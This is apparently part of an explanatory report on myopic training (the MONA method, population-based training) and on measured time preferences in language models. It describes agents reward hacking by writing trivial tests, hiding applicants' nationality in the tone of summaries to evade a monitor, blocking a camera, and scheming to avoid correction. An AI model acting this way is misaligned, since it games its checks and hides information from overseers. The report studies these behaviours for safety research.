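An agent that gave no weight to later steps would have no reason to sacrifice current reward for its own survival, or to behave well during a test in order to misbehave afterwards. *Open Problems in Myopia*, by Hubinger and a co-author, discusses an agent that imitates a person and cares only about the current step. This agent would never imitate badly now to make its later imitation easier, though any imperfect imitation could still be unsafe. The essay says such agents have a "time discount rate of zero", which in this report's terms is a discount *factor* of zero.

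Myopic training could also prevent some forms of *reward hacking*, in which an agent gets a high reward in a way its designers would reject if they understood it. In some hacks, the first step leads to reward only through a later step. With γ = 0, training gives the first step no credit for that later reward. But it gives no credit for useful preparation either, so in take-or-invest the agent would always take.

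### MONA

Farquhar and colleagues, who work at Google DeepMind, propose a way to keep the useful preparation. Their method, *myopic optimization with non-myopic approval* (MONA), trains the agent to choose the action a in state s that maximizes

r_I(s,a) + r_A(s,a)

Here r_I is the immediate reward and r_A is an *approval* reward, an overseer's forecast of how much the action will help later. Ordinary reinforcement learning would add the actual later rewards instead of r_A. In take-or-invest, for example, the agent will invest if the overseer gives an approval of 2 for investing and 0 for taking.

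The agent therefore learns only long-term strategies whose individual steps look useful to the overseer. Farquhar and colleagues prove that, at each step, a MONA agent has no incentive to control later states or rewards, but it still has an incentive to make the overseer overrate its current action.

"MONA: Myopic Optimization with Non-myopic Approval Can Mitigate Multi-step Reward Hacking" compares MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. Both methods receive the same rewards and differ only in that ordinary reinforcement learning counts rewards from later steps toward earlier ones.

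A Gemini 1.5 Flash model wrote ten test cases for a programming problem and then a program to solve it. A language model scored the tests from 0 to 1 for being valid and correct, but not for how thoroughly they covered the problem. The program's score, also from 0 to 1, depended on how many of these tests it passed. Gemini was already good at such problems, so it was prompted to act as a bad programmer to leave room for improvement.

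Over ten runs, ordinary training taught the model to write correct but trivial tests, such as tests that all had the same answer, so that poor programs could pass. The model earned more training reward than models trained with MONA but did worse on separate, high-quality tests. The MONA models also tried trivial tests during training but didn't learn to rely on them.

The model first rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality, then accepted or rejected it after seeing only the rewritten version. A monitor penalized any mention of nationality. The researchers built the data so that the right answer matched the applicant's nationality every time and the sign of their cash flow 70% of the time.

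Over five runs, both methods kept the monitor's penalty below 0.002 on a scale of 0 to 1. But the ordinary agent scored higher than is possible without knowing the applicant's nationality, while the MONA agent scored about as high as is possible without it. When the researchers changed only the nationality on each application, the ordinary agent's performance fell sharply and the MONA agent's did not. The ordinary agent had learned to hide nationality in its tone, describing a Welsh applicant's finances neutrally and an English applicant's identical finances with suspicion.

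The researchers once accidentally reversed the monitor's reward, so the agent was rewarded for mentioning nationality, but it still hid the information in its tone. They suspect the model was already reluctant to mention nationality before this training. The experiment therefore shows that ordinary training can produce a hidden code, but not that the monitor caused it.

In a grid world with two boxes, an agent earns 1 for pushing a box into a hole and loses 0.01 per step. A camera ends the episode when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing in both. With accurate approval, an agent that optimized one step at a time pushed in a single box, while agents with long enough horizons blocked the camera. With random errors in the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to complete the task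 reliably, but some intermediate horizons still gave good results without the agent blocking the camera.

These intermediate agents count the next M steps in full and rely on approval for everything later. This resembles the receding-horizon control described in the first section. Rewards beyond the cutoff can still influence the agent indirectly, because they shape how it will act at later steps, and those actions affect the rewards it counts now.

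### What MONA gives up

MONA can't prevent hacks that need only one step. In the programming task, for example, the model could write a program that stores the expected answer to each test. Farquhar and colleagues also state that MONA doesn't guarantee that multi-step hacks won't occur, because it removes only the incentive that reinforcement learning creates for them. A model that acquired some other motive earlier in training might still carry them out.

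MONA's main drawback is that it limits capability. Almost by definition, it earns less of the measured reward than ordinary training, because it doesn't learn good strategies that the overseer fails to recognize. The researchers give the example of move 37 in the second game that AlphaGo, Google DeepMind's Go program, played against Lee Sedol in 2016. Experts first took the move for a mistake and later judged it brilliant. MONA would have had difficulty finding it, because no overseer would have approved of it in advance. Farquhar and colleagues think MONA could still exceed human performance, but they advise against using it on current systems, for which they consider better monitoring sufficient.

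As part of Google DeepMind's broader plan, Shah, Irpan and colleagues (2025) propose two lines of defense in *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security*. Developers first try to train a model with the right goals, then use monitoring and access controls to limit the damage if that fails. They caution against training on a monitor's verdicts, since the model may learn to hide bad behavior instead of giving it up.

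### Can approval replace later rewards?

Richard Ngo had already questioned the value of myopic training in a 2020 essay that Farquhar and colleagues cite. He argued that approval and reward are interchangeable in principle. Pitis's formula for turning utilities into rewards also works with approval in place of utility. A far-sighted agent trained on the resulting rewards and a myopic one trained on the approval itself would make the same choices if both learned perfectly. If approval is safer, it must be because people's mistakes in giving approval do less harm than their mistakes in giving rewards.

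Defenders of myopic training argue that a far-sighted agent searches for any sequence of actions that leads to a wrongly rewarded state. In a well-known example, a program playing a boat-racing game circled to collect points instead of finishing the race. An overseer who had to approve each action would not have approved of the circling. Critics such as Ngo reply that someone who watched closely enough to judge each action could also have noticed the problem and corrected the reward.

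Another objection is that approval requires the overseer to forecast the consequences of each action. Suppose an agent sends an email. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the designer can wait for the reply before giving a reward, and the algorithm will then pass credit back to the email. With myopic training, the overseer has to judge the email immediately. The overseer could instead wait until the end of the task and then approve or disapprove of every action, but if the agent's early actions have misled the overseer by then, the overseer will approve of those actions.

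Farquhar and colleagues tested a similar shortcut in the loan task. They let a fixed copy of a model finish each task and used the result as the approval for the first step. The agent learned to signal nationality through the tone of its summaries, and the copy responded to that tone. Multi-step hacking returned even though training was still myopic. This supports the objection that approval based on actual results can be more accurate but gives up much of the protection.

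The disagreement is sharpest over power-seeking. If an overseer approves of whatever seems likely to gather more berries, a myopic agent may learn to acquire land and tools, just as a far-sighted one would. Defenders answer that the overseer would refuse to approve an attempt to take over the world. The overseer would then have to recognize such an attempt from its individual steps, so many defenders assume the overseer is more capable than the agent, perhaps because other AI systems assist it. Both sides agree that myopic training doesn't by itself make an agent think myopically.

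### Learners with γ = 0 that acted for the future

Even when the training algorithm uses γ = 0, another part of the training process may reward effects on the future. *Hidden Incentives for Auto-Induced Distributional Shift* (Krueger, Maharaj and Leike, 2020) tests this with a game in which an agent plays against its own previous action. The table shows the agent's reward at each step.

| Previous action | Defect now | Cooperate now |
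|---|---|---|
| Defected | −1/2 | −1 |
| Cooperated | 1/2 | 0 |

Defecting always raises the current reward by 1/2 but lowers the next one by 1. An agent should therefore cooperate if γ is above 1/2 and defect if it is below. An agent that always cooperates earns 0 per step, and one that always defects earns −1/2 per step after the first. The researchers wanted agents with γ = 0 to defect, since cooperating would show that they were acting for the future.

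A simple policy-gradient learner with γ = 0 almost always learned to defect. Under *population-based training*, which runs many learners in parallel and regularly replaces the worst 20% with copies of the best 20%, many learners cooperated even though each still had γ = 0. This happened especially in large populations (up to 1,000 learners) with frequent replacement.

Krueger and colleagues identify two likely causes of this cooperation. Selection operates over a longer period than each learner's own updates, so it can favor learners that benefit from their earlier cooperation. Even when selection uses the reward from only one step, it can favor cooperation, because a learner that cooperates now probably also cooperated at the previous step and so tends to have a higher reward.

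They tested the two explanations separately. When they replaced population-based training with an outer algorithm that maximized the sum of recent rewards, cooperation appeared only if the sum covered more than one step, which supports the first explanation. To test the second, they used Q-learning with γ = 0 and no outer algorithm, and 10 of 30 agents learned to cooperate most of the time.

The Q-learning agents' reward estimates did not separate the effect of an action from the effect of the situation in which they usually took it. An agent that switches from cooperating to defecting receives 1/2 once and then −1/2 at each further step. Its average reward for defecting soon falls to its average for cooperating, and it switches back. In the cooperating agents, the estimates for both actions stayed near −0.07. Agents cooperated in this way only when they started with an artificial memory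 of a bad defection and in the state that follows cooperation. Without these conditions, every agent learned to defect.

Krueger and colleagues also tried a remedy they call *context swapping*, which moves the learners between copies of the environment at every step so that each learner's cooperation benefits a different learner. This brought cooperation close to the level seen without population-based training, though cooperation still reached 20% in some small populations.

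They then simulated a news service with ten types of reader and ten types of article. Showing readers an article increased their interest in its topic, and readers who liked what they saw used the service more. The recommender's only task was to predict clicks. In 20 trials, population-based training produced more accurate predictions but also made the readers' interests and the mix of readers change faster. Above 60% accuracy, recommenders trained this way caused larger changes than equally accurate ones that weren't. Context swapping didn't help here.

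The simulation's rules made some change in the readers inevitable, so it doesn't show how much real recommenders change people. In practice, the credit horizon depends on the whole development process. If a company scores each recommendation immediately but keeps whichever version retains the most users after a month, its selection process has a one-month horizon.

### Goals that reach beyond the episode

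Even if training credits each action only with rewards from a short period, the agent's goals may extend beyond that period. Suppose a program is trained to collect coins in episodes of 100 steps, and nothing carries over from one episode to the next. Training could produce an agent that aims to collect coins in the current episode, or one that aims to collect as many as possible over its whole existence. Both would act identically in training and earn the same rewards. If the program is later used where savings carry over, the second agent may give up coins today to have more next year.

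If savings do carry over during training, the second agent may sacrifice reward in one episode for the sake of the next, and training will tend to correct this. But an agent that understands its situation might avoid correction by collecting coins as its designers want, and pursue its own goal later. This is an example of *scheming*, the subject of Carlsmith's 2023 report *Scheming AIs*.

Carlsmith argues that training models to pursue long-term goals makes goals that extend beyond the episode more likely, whether the training uses long episodes or short ones designed to encourage long-term optimization. His argument therefore seems to apply to MONA. Its credit horizon is one step, but it rewards actions for their expected usefulness over a much longer period, and an agent could come to value those distant results for their own sake. But MONA gives the agent no additional reward for achieving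 them. The MONA experiments tested the agents' behavior and didn't measure how far ahead their goals reached.

### Time preferences in language models

Most reinforcement learning of language models assigns no credit for anything that happens after a response ends. The models' outputs still express preferences about money over months and years, and researchers have tried to measure these preferences with the methods economists use on people.

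In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked language models to choose between $1,000 now and a different amount after 1 to 60 months. For each delay, they estimated the later amount that a model valued as much as $1,000 now. If that amount is $1,500, for example, the delay has a weight of 1,000/1,500, or about 0.67. GPT-4o's weights closely followed a hyperbola, and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. Across models, the hyperbola fitted better as general ability increased, but the analysis left out models whose answers were too inconsistent to give a usable curve.

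Mazeika and colleagues conclude that larger models place considerable weight on the future, but the shape of a discount curve doesn't establish this. For example, a hyperbola with k = 0.2 per month gives a reward five years away a weight of 0.08, while an exponential with γ = 0.99 per month gives it 0.55. The study also measured every delay from the present, so its results don't show whether a model would reverse its choice as a payment approached.

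*EconEvals* (2025) asked 16 models to choose, on a user's behalf, between $100 now and a larger amount after one month, six months, one year or five years. It repeated each question 20 times, reversing the order of the options half the time, and found the annual interest rate that best matched each model's choices. The rates ranged from 3.8% for GPT-5 mini to 11.4% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which correspond to effective horizons of roughly 27 and 9 years.

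These answers were fairly consistent. On a scale where 1 means a single rate explains every choice, the models scored from 0.75 to 0.98, and newer models tended to score higher. Giving the user one of 36 different names had no significant effect. When the prompt specified an interest rate, the 15 models tested this way made the right choice at least 94% of the time.

A study that asked different questions found much higher discount rates. In *Temporal Preference Concepts and their Functions in a Large Language Model*, Rios-Sialer, Darveshi and colleagues (2026) used a standard questionnaire of 27 choices, fitted a hyperbola, and found values of k three to eight times lower than the human figure of about 0.013 per day. The models were therefore more patient than people, but even the lowest of these values would make $100 now worth as much as about $159 in a year. The corresponding amounts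 in *EconEvals* are between $104 and $112. The two studies also used different models, so the questions may not explain the whole gap.

With small sums the implied rate can be higher still. In an exchange in *Temporal Preferences in Language Models for Long-Horizon Assistance* (2025), a model chose 17 cents in one week over 20 cents in four weeks, which implies a rate of more than 1,500% a year. It described its answers as a common pattern and mentioned hyperbolic discounting. That explanation could come from the model's knowledge of how people behave rather than from a preference of its own.

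Some results don't fit any ordinary discount curve. *Artificial Finance* (2025) compared seven models with people in 53 countries. The models were generally among the more patient, but four of them had an estimated discount factor above 1, as if they preferred to be paid later. *Sparks of Rationality* (2026) reports that most of the models it tested, including several reasoning models, did not become steadily more likely to wait as the reward for waiting grew or the delay shrank. The earlier *LLM economicus?* (Ross, Kim and Lo, 2024) found that every model it tested discounted more steeply than people do.

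Researchers can also change these preferences without retraining the model. Rios-Sialer and colleagues added a fixed pattern to the internal activity of Qwen3-4B, a small open model, as it produced answers. This multiplied the odds that it would choose a long-term answer over a short-term one by about 3.4, and the opposite pattern shifted it towards short-term answers. Stronger changes made its writing worse. *Intertemporal Preference Steering in Qwen3 via Contrastive Activation Addition* (2026) reports that a pattern derived from general short-term and long-term answers also affected the model's advice about money.

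### From answers to conduct

A model's advice about money may have little to do with its own goals. Rates of 4% to 11% are close to what a user could earn by investing or would pay on a loan, so a model could base its advice on them from its knowledge of finance, without having a time preference of its own. *EconEvals* leaves open whether the rates it measured would hold in other contexts.

Rios-Sialer and colleagues tested whether models consider time when it matters to a decision. They asked models to choose between $20,000 in six months and at least $100,000 in ten years, given a deadline. When the deadline was one to five years away, only the first option could pay out in time. Qwen3-4B chose the second about half the time, and its choice depended mostly on the order of the options. Of the 30 models tested, only leading commercial ones, including Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5.4 and the Claude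 models, chose correctly at least 95% of the time. Some of the smaller Claude models did so with a simple rule that failed at longer deadlines.

Mazeika and colleagues provide some evidence that a model's stated preferences predict its other answers. When they asked open-ended questions, such as which painting to save from a fire, the largest models named the option they had ranked highest more than 60% of the time. Larger models also tended to assign lower ranks to outcomes that gave an AI coercive power. But these were answers to hypothetical questions, and none of the questions about money asked a model to give up something now to keep itself running or gain influence later.
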